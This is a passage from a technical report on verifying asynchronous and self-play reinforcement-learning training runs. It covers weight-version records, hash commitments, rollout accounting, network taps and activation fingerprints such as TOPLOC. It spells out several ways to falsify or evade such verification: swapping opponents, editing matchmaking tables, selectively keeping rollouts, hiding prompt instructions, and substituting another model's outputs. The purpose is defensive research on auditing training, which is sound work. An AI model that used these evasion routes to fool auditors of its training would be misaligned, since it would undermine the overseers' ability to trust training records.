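In self-play, a model learns a game by playing against itself or its own earlier versions, so different policy versions may generate the two sides of a rollout. Both versions matter because the opponent's moves affect the situations the learning side faces and the reward it receives. If a developer secretly replaced the opponent with a program that always loses, every move on the learning side could still come from the declared version, but the rewards would come from playing a different opponent from the one in the transcript.

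*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. The latest policy played against itself in 80 per cent of training games. In the other 20 per cent, it played against past versions so that it would not forget how to deal with strategies that recent versions no longer used.

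The system gives each past opponent i a score q_i and chooses it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). Every 10 iterations, it adds the current policy to the pool with a score equal to the highest so far. When the current policy beats opponent i, the score changes to

q_i − 0.01 / (N · p_i),

where N is the number of past opponents. If the opponent wins, its score stays the same. With four equally rated opponents, each has a 25 per cent chance of selection. One defeat lowers the loser's score by 0.01 and its chance to about 24.8 per cent. The effect of a single game is tiny, but the results of many games add up until the system rarely picks opponents that the current policy beats easily. The order of the results matters as well, since each reduction depends on the probability at that moment. A verifier who wanted to check the choice of an opponent would therefore need the earlier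 results in order.

A game could take up to two hours to play. Early in the project, the machines played whole games with one version of the policy before sending the data to the learner, which was thousands of gradient steps ahead by then. The resulting gradients were "often useless or destructive". In the final system, the machines sent data every 256 steps, or about 34 seconds of play, and received new weights about once a minute. A 45-minute game produced about 80 pieces of data. The policy could change several times during the game, much as it can during a long response from a language model.

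The machines that ran the games sent their observations to a separate pool of machines, which held the policy weights and returned the actions. A record of which policy version chose an action would therefore have to come from that pool.

Berner and colleagues measured how much old data slowed training by holding data back in an artificial queue. In these smaller-scale experiments, which covered about a week of early training, adding about eight versions of staleness slowed training significantly, although it delayed the data by only a few minutes. They count a new version every 32 gradient steps, so eight versions is a lag of 256 updates. They designed the full system to keep staleness between 0 and 1 versions.

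They also tested the effect of reusing data. Sample reuse is the rate at which the learner uses samples divided by the rate at which the games produce them. A sample reuse of 2 or 3 could double training time. At the highest level tested, measured at 6.3, the model's skill rating levelled off below 75, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a hand-written program that can beat beginners scores about 105. The lowest level, 0.57, gave the best result. Because the learner draws samples at random, even at an average of 1 it uses some samples twice and others never, so producing more data than it can use reduces repetition.

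These figures are less precise than they look. Berner and colleagues increased reuse by reducing the number of machines playing games, which also reduced the variety of the games, and they lacked the resources to repeat every experiment. Still, an extra 256 updates of lag was enough to slow OpenAI Five, while Ape-X learned well from data up to 3,000 updates old. The tasks differed, but the learning algorithms probably explain much of the gap. Q-learning can in principle use actions from any policy, whereas OpenAI Five used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly and works best with recent data. A verifier therefore can't judge whether a given lag is normal without knowing the algorithm.

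The developers kept using asynchronous training despite the drawbacks of stale data. A synchronous run with no staleness needed a similar number of iterations to reach a given level of skill, but took nearly three times as long.

OpenAI Five's buffer was also spread over many machines. Each GPU used for learning had its own buffer of 4,096 samples and drew 120 of them at random for each update. At the peak, 1,536 GPUs averaged their results, so a single update could use more than 184,000 samples.

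### AlphaStar's league

A common problem in self-play is that a model can keep improving against its latest opponent without becoming stronger overall. This can happen when strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Playing against past versions of the model partly solves the problem. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, addressed it by training a group of agents together, which they called a league. Their system, AlphaStar, reached a rating above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players of StarCraft II, a strategy game.

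The league had twelve agents in training:

- Three main agents, one for each race, learned to beat every other player. They played 35 per cent of their games against the current main agents and 50 per cent against past players of all kinds. The other 15 per cent were against past main agents that they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. If they were winning less than 20 per cent of those games, they sometimes practised against older copies of the main agents instead.
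- Six league exploiters played against all past players to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

DeepMind (2019) compares the exploiters to friends who help a player train by exposing flaws in that player's game. In a smaller test with one map and one race, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' skill rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

From time to time, the system saved a frozen copy of an agent and added it to the league as a new player. This added almost 900 players over 44 days. After saving a copy of a main exploiter, the system reset the exploiter to its starting weights, which came from training on human games. It reset a league exploiter in the same way with a probability of 25 per cent. An exploiter's weights can thus jump back to an earlier point, and a verifier who expected each set of weights to follow from the previous one by an ordinary update would find a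 break in the record.

A program called the coordinator chose the opponents. It kept a table of how often each agent beat each player. Agent A met past player B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over all the candidates C. The usual choice was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, with a larger p concentrating the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2, and an agent beats three past players in 90, 50 and 20 per cent of games. The values of f are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the coordinator picks these players with probabilities of about 1, 28 and 71 per cent. If the table wrongly gave the last player a win rate of 90 per cent as well, its chance would fall from 71 to less than 4 per cent. By changing one number in the table, a developer could thus change most of the data the agent learns from, without altering a single game.

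AlphaStar also had a replay buffer, and its learner used each piece of data twice. During training, the function that estimated the agent's chances of winning received the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. A verifier would therefore need data from both sides of the game to re-execute an update, even if only one side was learning.

### One update traced back

Suppose a verifier wants to account for the update from version 50,000 to version 50,001 of the main agent that plays Terran, one of the three races. The version and player numbers are invented, but the steps follow the design of Vinyals and colleagues.

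1. The batch contains 512 sequences of play. One of them comes from a game between version 49,990 of the Terran agent and player 212, a frozen copy of a main exploiter.
2. The coordinator chose player 212 because, according to its table, the Terran agent beat that player only 30 per cent of the time.
3. The figure of 30 per cent comes from earlier games between the two. Some were training games, in which the Terran agent used older versions of its weights. Others were games that separate evaluation programs ran to improve the table.
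4. Player 212 had learned by playing against the main agents, including, say, version 30,000 of the Terran agent. An earlier version of the Terran agent therefore helped to train the opponent that the later version now faces.
5. Every line of descent eventually leads back to policies trained on recordings of 971,000 human games. The Terran agent's starting policy also enters the update directly, because the learner penalizes the agent for moving too far from it.

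A verifier doesn't always need all five steps. Re-executing the update takes only the old weights, the optimizer state, the starting policy and the batch. Checking whether version 49,990 could have chosen the Terran agent's moves also takes that version and everything the agent had observed up to that point. Checking the opponent's moves takes the weights of player 212 as well. Only a verifier who suspects the developer of choosing convenient opponents has to examine the table and the games behind it.

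### Counting the links

The history of a synchronous run with one model is almost a chain of versions and batches. Even in a league much smaller than AlphaStar's, the history branches and the branches meet again.

Suppose a main agent and an exploiter both start from policy S. The main agent plays itself (game 1), and the learner produces version M1 from that game. The exploiter, still using policy S, plays M1 (game 2) and learns from that game, and the system saves the updated exploiter as frozen player F. An evaluation program then has M1 play F (game 3) and enters the result in the matchmaking table. M1 loses, so the coordinator picks F as M1's next opponent (game 4). The learner produces M2 from this fourth game.

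| Item | What it depends on directly | Links |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | M1, game 4 | 2 |
| Game 4 | M1, F, the table | 3 |
| Table | Game 3 | 1 |
| Game 3 | M1, F | 2 |
| F | S, game 2 | 2 |
| Game 2 | S, M1 | 2 |
| M1 | S, game 1 | 2 |
| Game 1 | S | 1 |

The history of M2 has 15 links between nine items. Two updates of a single model in a synchronous run would have six links between five items, since each new version depends on the previous version and a batch, and each batch depends on one version. Replay buffers can add more links. For example, if the learner reused game 1 to produce M2, the history would have 16. In AlphaStar, if each of the 512 sequences in a batch came from a different game, one update would have 513 direct links, one to the previous weights and one to each game. Each game would have up to three links of its own, adding up to 1,536 more, although many would lead to the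 same few players.

Developers also make changes to a model that no learner computed. Over ten months, Berner and colleagues altered OpenAI Five's network more than twenty times to fit changes in the game or in their own design, using methods they called surgery. They also sometimes reverted to earlier versions, so some stretches of training did not lead to the final model. A transcript has to record a surgery as its own kind of link, with the weights before and after and the operation that turned one into the other.

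Frozen players are the easiest part of such a record because each needs only one hash, which the developer can publish as soon as the player joins the league. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, part of an open-source toolkit for this kind of training, already gives each player an ID, a training iteration and the location of its saved weights. The file at that location can change, so a verifier would still want the hash.

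Storing the players also takes little space. An AlphaStar policy needs 55 million weights to play, so at four bytes per weight all 900 players would take up about 200 gigabytes. Storing every version of the agents in training would take far more space, because their actors copied new weights every 10 seconds, or about 380,000 times in 44 days. That comes to more than 80 terabytes for one agent and about a petabyte for all twelve.

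A rule on training would also have to define which parts of the graph count as one model's training. Each AlphaStar agent trained on 32 of Google's AI chips. A transcript of only the Terran main agent would cover its 32 chips but omit the 352 used by the other eleven agents, even though the Terran agent learned from playing against them. Under a limit on total computing power, a developer would have a reason to declare the exploiters as separate projects. The same-run claim is also ambiguous, because a frozen exploiter comes from the same league as the Terran agent but from a different sequence of updates.

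## The case for recording every version and checking samples

Even in an asynchronous run, specific weights generated every rollout, and specific rollouts went into every update. Nobody can predict the order in which responses will finish, but the actors and the learner can log each event as it happens. If they do, the transcript can show which versions of the weights generated each rollout and which rollouts went into each update. A verifier can then check any one of these links by itself, without repeating the run in the same order.

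Such a record could be more useful than the step numbers of a synchronous run. A step number gives the version that should have generated a batch if the system kept to its schedule. An explicit entry with a hash commits the developer to a particular version, and the verifier can test whether that version generated the batch. No published work argues for this approach as a whole. The case for it combines practices already used in training systems with proposals for verifying other kinds of training, and most of what follows about asynchronous runs is inference.

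### What to record

In the earlier timeline, Actor B wrote a 1,200-token response while its weights changed twice. The table shows what the record of that rollout would contain.

| Field | Entry for actor B's response | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Source versions | Version 5 for tokens 1–300, version 6 for 301–900, version 7 for 901–1,200; whether the actor kept its cache at each change | Load the right weights for each part |
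| Weight hashes | One for each version, as the actor loaded it | Confirm that the archived weights are the declared ones |
| Token probabilities | 1,200 numbers from the actor's software | Compare them with a fresh calculation; recompute the importance ratios |
| Seeds | One for the choice of prompt, one for the choice of tokens | Detect hand-picked prompts and repeated attempts |
| Environment | The version of each tool and the text it returned | Run the tool calls again, if they are repeatable |
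| Reward checker | The hash of the program and the reward it gave | Score the response again |
| Opponents | None here; in self-play, each opponent's hash and the matchmaking table at that moment | Check the other side's moves and the choice of opponent |
| Buffer draw | None here; with a replay buffer, the entries drawn, their probabilities and the random number | Check that the draw was random |
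| Fate | Used in the update from version 8 to version 9 | Balance the account of all rollouts |

Some systems already record several of these fields for other purposes. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts generated by outside contributors around the world. A contributor who could choose the problems might pick easy ones, so each actor has to select its problems with a seed equal to its address multiplied by the step number, plus the number of submissions it has already made for that step. Validator machines repeat the calculation and reject any file with the wrong problems.

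The record also has to state which probabilities the learner used. In INTELLECT-2, the probabilities from the actors' software were not numerically stable, so the learner calculated its own, using the policy at the start of the training step instead of the one that had generated the rollouts. A verifier who recomputed the update with the actors' probabilities would get a different result from the learner's, even if the run was honest.

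All this takes up little space. INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 responses per step. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, and storing each token's identity and probability took eight bytes, one step would add about 330 MB to the record, compared with the 62 GB of weights the learner sent out after each step.

### The order of commitments

A developer who could write the record after the run could invent fields that all agree. The developer therefore has to publish hashes during the run, in an order that makes fabrication as difficult as possible.

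The developer has to send the verifier a hash of each version before any actor generates rollouts with it. Otherwise the developer could take responses from a larger model, train a version until it gave those responses high probabilities, and then claim that this version had produced them. INTELLECT-2 already computes such hashes. The learner's machines send out a hash with each new version, and each actor checks its downloaded weights against it. If they don't match, the actor discards its copy and tries the next version. This protects contributors from penalties for using corrupted weights. For a transcript, the developer would also have to send the same 32-byte hash to the verifier.

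The developer has to record the hash of each rollout before the update that uses it, so that they cannot swap in other rollouts after seeing the result. A single hash can cover a whole batch if the developer uses a Merkle tree, which combines the rollouts' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To show later that a rollout was in a batch of 4,096, the developer reveals that rollout and 12 hashes from the tree.

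A developer who publishes early can still invent a rollout in the minutes before its hash is due. The sampling seed should therefore also be fixed in advance, for example by computing it from the hash of the weights, the prompt number and a random value from the verifier. This adapts Choi and colleagues' method for fixed datasets, and it would leave an honest actor with only one possible response. But it works only if the generation software always produces the same tokens from the same seed.

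The verifier's random choice of which links to examine comes last, because a developer who knew it in advance could falsify all the other links. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to verify the pre-training of large models in which the verifier signs the end of a stretch of commitments before opening the seed that selects what to check. This seed is separate from the seeds that the training uses.

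None of these rules requires the actors to wait for each other. Actor A's response must come after the hash of version 5 and before the update from version 8, but its hash can appear before or after actor B's. For a long response, the actor could also publish a hash of the tokens so far each time its weights change, so that the developer could not rewrite the early tokens while the actor was still generating the rest.

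### Accounting for every rollout

The rollouts in a batch may be a small, selected part of what the actors generated. A group of responses that all received the same reward provides no learning signal for GRPO, since every response's advantage is zero. In INTELLECT-2, the actors therefore keep generating until the learner has a full batch of responses with non-zero advantages. How much this discards depends on the difficulty of the problems. If a model solves a problem 95 per cent of the time, the learner will drop 44 per cent of groups of 16 because every response is correct. If the model solves it half the time, the learner will almost never drop a group.

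Outside contributors also generate the rollouts for Templar Research's *grail-v0*, and they produce three to four times as many as its learner can use. The learner first drops groups whose rollouts all have the same reward. It then ranks the remaining groups by their reward per token and how much their rewards vary, and keeps only the top fraction.

Filters like these are good engineering, but they also let a dishonest developer steer training with genuine data. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's responses show a trait that a rule forbids developers to train for, and the actors generate four times as many responses as the learner needs. The developer can raise the share of such responses in the batches from 5 to 20 per cent by choosing which quarter to use. A verifier who saw only the batches would find nothing wrong, because the declared versions generated every response, the rewards are correct,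 and the updates follow from the batches.

The transcript therefore has to account for everything the actors generated:

generated = used + discarded + pending.

Pending rollouts are still in progress or waiting in a queue when the accounting period ends, and they carry over into the next. If the actors began 40,000 responses in a day, the learner used 10,000 and the filters discarded 28,500, the other 1,500 should appear at the start of the next day's account. With a replay buffer, the account also has to include how many times the learner used each rollout. If a system deletes part of a response, as in RollVerify, the account should also include the deleted tokens.

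For each discarded rollout, the developer states which rule removed it, and the verifier can reapply the declared rules to see whether the same rollouts remain. The ranking in grail-v0 depends only on rewards and lengths, so a verifier could repeat it without the text of the responses and check the rewards and lengths for a sample of rollouts.

Discarded rollouts also matter for limits on computing power. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the actors used about 4.5 times as much computation as the learner. A transcript that omitted half of the actors' output would leave out about 40 per cent of the run's computation.

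If each actor numbers its rollouts, a gap in the numbers shows that a rollout was omitted. Responses that an actor never numbered leave no gap, so this check can't detect them.

### Storing the versions

A verifier can check a source version only if someone has kept it. In INTELLECT-2, the servers that passed new weights to the actors stored only the last five versions, to save disk space and because the system usually rejected rollouts from older versions anyway. A verifier checking a rollout a week later could not have loaded the weights that produced it.

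Keeping more versions is practical. The INTELLECT-2 weights take up 62 GB in bfloat16, which uses two bytes per number, so storing the versions from 400 broadcasts would take about 25 TB. The learner made eight updates per broadcast, so these copies would span 3,200 updates. The 2,800 versions in between never reached an actor, so they could not have produced any rollouts. For a model with 405 billion parameters, each copy would take about 810 GB and a hundred copies 81 TB, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider modest compared with the storage that large clusters already have.

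Developers can also store only the weights that changed. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 per cent of the bfloat16 weights stay exactly the same from one update to the next. Their system sends the actors a patch listing the positions and new values of the changed weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a patch took about 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for a full copy. One full copy and 400 patches would need about 57 GB instead of 5.6 TB. At the same ratio, the 25 TB in the INTELLECT-2 example would shrink to about 250 GB, though patches that each covered eight updates would be larger.

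The patches contain new values instead of differences to add, so no rounding errors build up. A verifier who applies them in order gets exactly the weights the actor had, and their hash matches the one the developer published.

With these copies, the verifier can re-score a response, because the actors used the same bfloat16 weights to generate it. The copies are not enough to re-execute the learner's updates, since the learner usually keeps a more precise version of each weight in four bytes. For example, if a weight is 0.75, the next bfloat16 value is about 0.004 away, so the rounded copy stays at 0.75 until the precise weight has moved by about 0.002. If each update moves the weight by 0.000003 in the same direction, that takes about 650 updates. Until then, a verifier who starts from the copy cannot tell how far the precise weight has moved or when the copy will change.

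To re-execute an update, the verifier needs the full-precision weights and the optimizer state. The common Adam optimizer stores two four-byte numbers alongside each four-byte weight, so each weight takes up 12 bytes instead of two. For a model the size of INTELLECT-2, one such set would take about 370 GB, and 400 sets would take about 150 TB. Patches would save little space, because nearly all of these numbers change in every update.

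A developer could limit storage by keeping the full sets only until the verifier has made a random selection. At 50 broadcasts a day, one day's sets would take up about 19 TB. At the end of the day, the developer would publish the last commitments, the verifier would choose a few updates, and the developer could delete the rest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly suggest keeping a moving window of recent weights. They note that to sample from the whole run, the developer must either keep everything or be able to regenerate the missing states from saved checkpoints. Re-execution errors accumulate, so those checkpoints would have to be close together unless the software was fully deterministic.

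### How many links to check

If a fraction f of the links in a record are false and the verifier examines m of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false link is

1 − (1 − f)^m.

If 1 per cent of links are false, a verifier that checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false link. This chance hardly depends on the size of the record. In 400 steps of 4,096 responses each, the learner would use more than 1.6 million rollouts, and the verifier would need to examine only about one in 5,500.

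Random checks are less likely to catch rare violations. If only one rollout in a thousand is false, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to get back to 95 per cent. There are also far fewer updates than rollouts, and each can do more damage. If one update in a run of 3,200 is false, 300 checks have only a 9 per cent chance of finding it, and one false update might be all a developer needs to swap in weights trained elsewhere. The verifier could improve the odds by also checking the updates that moved the weights furthest, as Jia and colleagues proposed. Each kind of link needs its own sample, because 300 genuine rollouts are no evidence that the matchmaking table is correct.

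The formula assumes that the verifier always recognizes a false link. If the test for rollouts catches only half of the false ones, the chance of detection falls from 95 to 78 per cent, and the verifier needs 600 checks to bring it back to 95. If the test also wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest rollouts, 300 checks will produce three false alarms on average. The verifier therefore needs to consider the test's error rates, as well as the number of checks, when judging whether flagged rollouts are evidence of cheating.

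The grail-v0 system already checks samples routinely after the rollouts are generated. It divides time into windows of about six minutes. Actors generate rollouts in one window with the weights published at the end of the previous one, so the window identifies which version of the weights produced a rollout. In the next window, validators check a small selection of actors and rollouts, and sometimes only a few positions within a rollout. By then the learner is already training on the same data. Templar Research accept that a false rollout may influence one window of training, because a contributor who fails the main test is banned for about two hours and loses income.

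This does not apply directly to a regulated developer. In grail-v0 and INTELLECT-2, the validators protect the learner against strangers who run the actors. A regulated developer would probably own the actors, the learner and the validators, and could falsify all their records consistently.

### A faithful record and an honest recorder

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, built a ledger of the kind described here for very small agents. They learned two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm, in an ordinary run without asynchronous actors. The ledger turns every action and every update into an entry and links each entry to the previous one:

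h_t = H(h_(t−1) ∥ entry_t),

where H is a hash function and ∥ means that one piece of data follows the other. If someone alters an old entry, its hash and all later ones no longer match. The entry for an update contains the step number, a hash of the gradients, and the hashes of the weights before and after.

The ledger covered eight training seeds for each task and 14,400 updates in all. A separate program repeated nearly 2.9 million recorded actions in the simulated environments, starting from the recorded seeds, and every result matched exactly. The final weights were byte-for-byte the same whether or not the program that extracts rules from the log ran alongside training. Liu changed one reward in a copy of a log without recomputing the hashes, and the checking program rejected the copy at that entry. That test covered only one log, and all the results come from one hardware and software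 set-up.

An early version of the ledger included in its hashes an annotation that had no effect on training, so two identical runs could produce different hashes. Liu fixed this by hashing only what affects the optimization. An asynchronous system would have to make the same distinction for many more fields. For example, when a response arrived may determine which batch it enters in one system but have no effect in another.

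Repeating the actions in the environment tests whether the environment responded as recorded, but not whether the declared policy chose those actions. If a human had balanced the pole and the developer had logged the moves as version 5's, repeating them would still move the pole exactly as recorded. Liu makes the broader point that re-execution "cannot establish that the recorder was honest".

The hash chain has the same limit, since an entry can be false when it is added. With early commitments, a dishonest developer has to invent the record during the run, which is harder than inventing it afterwards, but a developer with spare computers could do it. Ruling this out requires evidence that the developer does not control.

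### Evidence from outside the developer's records

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a trainer who produces all the commitments can invent a consistent set for a computation that never happened, so they add a network tap, a device that hashes the data passing between machines during training. In the stronger version, the verifier owns the device and attaches it to the cables. In the weaker version, the developer's network cards do the hashing with signed software, which a well-resourced opponent might subvert.

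When the verifier picks a step, the developer must show that the committed weights and data produce the committed results and the messages that the tap recorded. To keep the model secret, the developer uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the verifier confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing its inputs. Checking a random sample of a result's entries takes less computation than checking them all. By the formula above, a sample of 4,605 entries has a chance of about 1 in 10^20 of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of the result's entries.

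The proposal is still only a design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training and that a first version would take about 36 months. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for a full training step of a language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use.

It also covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning is among its 13 open problems, because the model's inputs are then themselves outputs of the model. The entry on this problem lists what the developer would have to add:

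- the random seed and sampling settings for each rollout, so that the committed policy yields the same response again
- the hash of the reference policy, if the algorithm penalizes the model for moving too far from one
- the program that gives the rewards, or a complete training record of its own if the reward comes from another trained model
- a check, for each sampled token, of whether the algorithm clipped its importance ratio.

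Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed program can decide the reward.

The entry treats each response as the output of one committed policy. For an asynchronous run, the proof would also need to include where each weight change occurred and how the cache was handled. The clipping check also depends on this information if the algorithm divides by the probability under the behaviour policy. Reproducing a response exactly may be the harder requirement. The proposal's measurements of deterministic software cover training steps, whereas an actor would have to reproduce thousands of successive token choices, and a tiny numerical difference in one could change the rest of the response.

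Compute accounting could help find rollouts that the developer never recorded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes data centres that keep a register of what their chips did. A verifier repeats some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and the developer argues that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating total compute from outside with sensors such as power meters.

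Suppose ten actor chips run for a day. Power readings indicate that they were busy for 230 of the 240 chip-hours, and a trial on the verifier's machines suggests that the declared rollouts needed 215. The other 15 chip-hours may be measurement error, but at 300 responses per chip-hour, they would also be enough to generate 4,500 responses in secret and keep the best.

Scher and Thiergart mainly have in mind detecting large training runs, which need many hidden chip-hours, whereas choosing favourable rollouts needs far fewer. Asynchronous actors also make the estimate less certain, because they may wait for tools and their speed depends on their software. In grail-v0, a single high-end GPU with the standard software produces about 128 rollouts per window, while the most productive contributor submits more than 7,000, probably with several GPUs and faster software. A verifier would have to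 know both the hardware and the software to judge whether a declared total was plausible. In a run like INTELLECT-2, a 5 per cent error in accounting for the actors' computation would equal more than a fifth of the learner's total computation.

Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could probably get around both taps and sensors until research on them has advanced considerably. They list detecting data designed to pass partial re-execution among the unsolved problems. They also discuss interviews and whistleblower protection, which would be available sooner. These methods directly address whether the recorder is honest, because people who falsify a record know that it is false, but the methods' success depends on how many people know and how loyal they remain.

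### What a weight broadcast reveals

A tap between the learner and the actors would capture new weights as they are sent. These messages could be easier to interpret than most training traffic, which often consists of partial sums whose layout depends on the communication software's settings. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list matching such partial sums to the declared calculation as one of their main unsolved problems. When a learner sends whole files of weights, as in INTELLECT-2, the verifier could assemble the file and compare its hash with the published one. If the learner sends patches, the verifier would also need the starting copy and all the patches since.

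An actor cannot use a version before receiving it. If the developer in the earlier timeline falsely attributed actor C's last tokens to version 7 and altered its own log to match, the tap would show that version 7 had not yet reached actor C when it generated them. In INTELLECT-2, a broadcast took 14 minutes on average, and actors with better connections received it earlier, so a verifier would need arrival times for each actor.

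The tap would not show when an actor stopped using an old version. Actor B could have kept using version 5 after versions 6 and 7 arrived, or stored all three on disk and switched between them. The broadcasts therefore establish only the newest version an actor could have used at a given time. Chips that log a hash of the weights in memory, as Shavit proposed, would narrow down the version, but only at the moments they logged.

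The taps would miss some transfers. In systems that generate and train on the same GPUs, new weights may never leave the machine, and neither kind of tap in the proposal can observe traffic inside a machine. A run spread over several data centres would need taps on links with different owners, and the taps' clocks would have to agree closely enough to put events in order.

A tap is also better at detecting foreign weights than foreign text. Sending a larger model to an actor would mean transferring many gigabytes, which a verifier would have good reason to question, although a model already on the actor's disk would cause no traffic. If the larger model ran elsewhere and sent only its answers, they would be easy to hide among the prompts and tool outputs that actors constantly receive, because an answer of 1,200 tokens takes up only about 5 kilobytes.

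## The case for attaching evidence to each rollout

A developer can write "version 5" in a record even if another version generated the response. Teams that train on rollouts from strangers face this problem with every submission, because contributors earn money for each rollout and could save computing power by running a smaller model than the one they received. These teams therefore require each rollout to include a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as evidence of which weights generated it. The fingerprint is easy to produce with the right weights and very hard to produce without running them.

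INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0 are the main working examples. Their developers designed the fingerprints to keep bad data out of training, not to serve an outside inspector, so applying them to transcripts is an inference. A zero-knowledge proof would give a stronger guarantee, but it is far too slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such system needs 986 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token response would take about 23 days.

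### TOPLOC in INTELLECT-2

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. The last layer's hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in a typical 8-billion-parameter model, determines the probabilities of the next token. Different weights produce different hidden states, so the hidden states are evidence of which weights were used. However, storing the last layer's hidden state takes about 8 kilobytes per token. Hashing it would save space, but identical weights give slightly different numbers on different hardware, so ordinary hashes would not match.

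TOPLOC is a fingerprint that is small and tolerates these differences. In INTELLECT-2, once an actor had checked the hash of its weights, the process had three steps:

1. As the actor generated a response, its software captured the final hidden states. For every 32 tokens, TOPLOC keeps only the 128 values furthest from zero and their positions, because rounding errors affect large values less than small ones.
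2. The software packed these values into 258 bytes and submitted them with the response.
3. A validator with the same weights ran the finished text through the model in a single pass, found the largest values itself and compared them with the fingerprint.

The packing uses a polynomial. Suppose the actor kept only two values, 5 at position 1 and 7 at position 2. The line y = 2x + 3 passes through both points, so the actor can record them as just 2 and 3. A validator whose largest values are also at positions 1 and 2 puts those positions into the formula and gets 5 and 7. If its largest value is instead 9 at position 4, the formula gives 11, which does not match. TOPLOC does the same with 128 points, using whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding. A response of 10,000 tokens would carry about 81 kilobytes of fingerprints.

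Checking is faster than generation because a model writes its tokens one at a time but can process a finished text all at once. Jaghouar and colleagues report that making the fingerprints slowed the actors by only about 1 per cent, and that validators can check responses up to 100 times faster than actors generate them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) give a lower estimate of 3 to 10 times in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The difference probably depends on how many responses the actor generates at once. Either speed is fast enough for a verifier who checks a few hundred rollouts.

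Ong and colleagues tested whether the fingerprint could distinguish changes to the model or prompt from ordinary differences in hardware and software. Each stored value has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives the finer digits. A fingerprint fails if more than 38 of its 128 exponents differ from the validator's, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree. With the same model on different GPUs and different attention software, at most 28 exponents differed. When a different model did the checking, at least 125 differed. Adding hidden instructions to the prompts also changed the fingerprint, and even a short instruction to praise tacos in every answer changed at least 67 exponents. This is useful for transcripts because a developer could otherwise leave out an instruction that shaped the rollouts.

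The test made no errors in either direction, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at the error statistics from some of the same experiments, and the models they compared were very different. They acknowledge that slight updates to a fine-tuned model are "significantly harder" to detect, and successive policy versions in reinforcement learning differ by such slight updates. They also think a smaller model is unlikely to be able to imitate a larger one's final hidden states unless the larger model is poorly trained. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes broader evidence, with a commitment to every hidden state and every block of weights.

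INTELLECT-2's validators also made simpler checks. A contributor could save computing power by ending responses early, so each response had to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker that the model gave a probability above 0.1. Rewards had to fall within set limits. The contributors' own machines ran the tests for programming problems, so a reward within the limits could still be wrong. In grail-v0, the validators recalculated the reward.

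### The grail proof and its 148 bits

The validators of Templar Research checked a still smaller fingerprint, at 16 positions in a response. For each position, the actor computed the fingerprint as follows:

1. It took the 32 numbers in the hidden state that were furthest from zero.
2. It replaced each number with a bucket from −15 to 15. The buckets follow a logarithmic scale, so they are wide for large numbers and narrow for small ones, and small hardware differences rarely move a number into another bucket.
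3. It multiplied each bucket by a random whole number from −127 to 127, which both sides derived from the same source of randomness, and added up the results. The sum, called a sketch, takes up four bytes.

The validator computed its own sketch and accepted the actor's if the two were close enough. The permitted difference started at 50 and increased for later tokens, because numerical errors build up over a response.

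Suppose a sketch used only three numbers, with buckets 12, −9 and 7 and random multipliers 40, −85 and 23. The sum is 480 + 765 + 161 = 1,406. If the validator's hardware puts the third number in bucket 6, the validator gets 1,383, an acceptable difference of 23. If the second number moved by one bucket, the difference would be 85, which is too much for an early token. The scheme therefore relies on honest hardware rarely moving a number to a different bucket. Templar Research report that false alarms were "essentially nonexistent".

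They also estimate how hard the proof is to forge. A sketch can take 121,921 values, and with a permitted difference of 100 the validator would accept 201 of them, so a random guess would succeed about 0.16 per cent of the time. The chance that 16 independent guesses all succeed is about 1 in 2^148, which they describe as 148 bits of security.

This calculation treats all sums as equally likely, but a sum of 32 random terms is much more likely to be near zero than near the ends of its range. The sums would spread most widely if every number fell in an outermost bucket, and even then always guessing zero would succeed about 1.3 per cent of the time. That reduces the 148 bits to at most about 100, which would still be far more than enough to protect against guessing.

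The larger problem is that a cheat would probably run another model instead of guessing. If that model's hidden states resemble those of the right one, many of its sketches will pass. If positions are independent, a model that passes half the time at each position has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing all 16. The chance rises to 19 per cent for a model that passes 90 per cent of the time at each position, and to 85 per cent for one that passes 99 per cent of the time. The 148 bits therefore do not measure how well the proof detects a nearly identical model.

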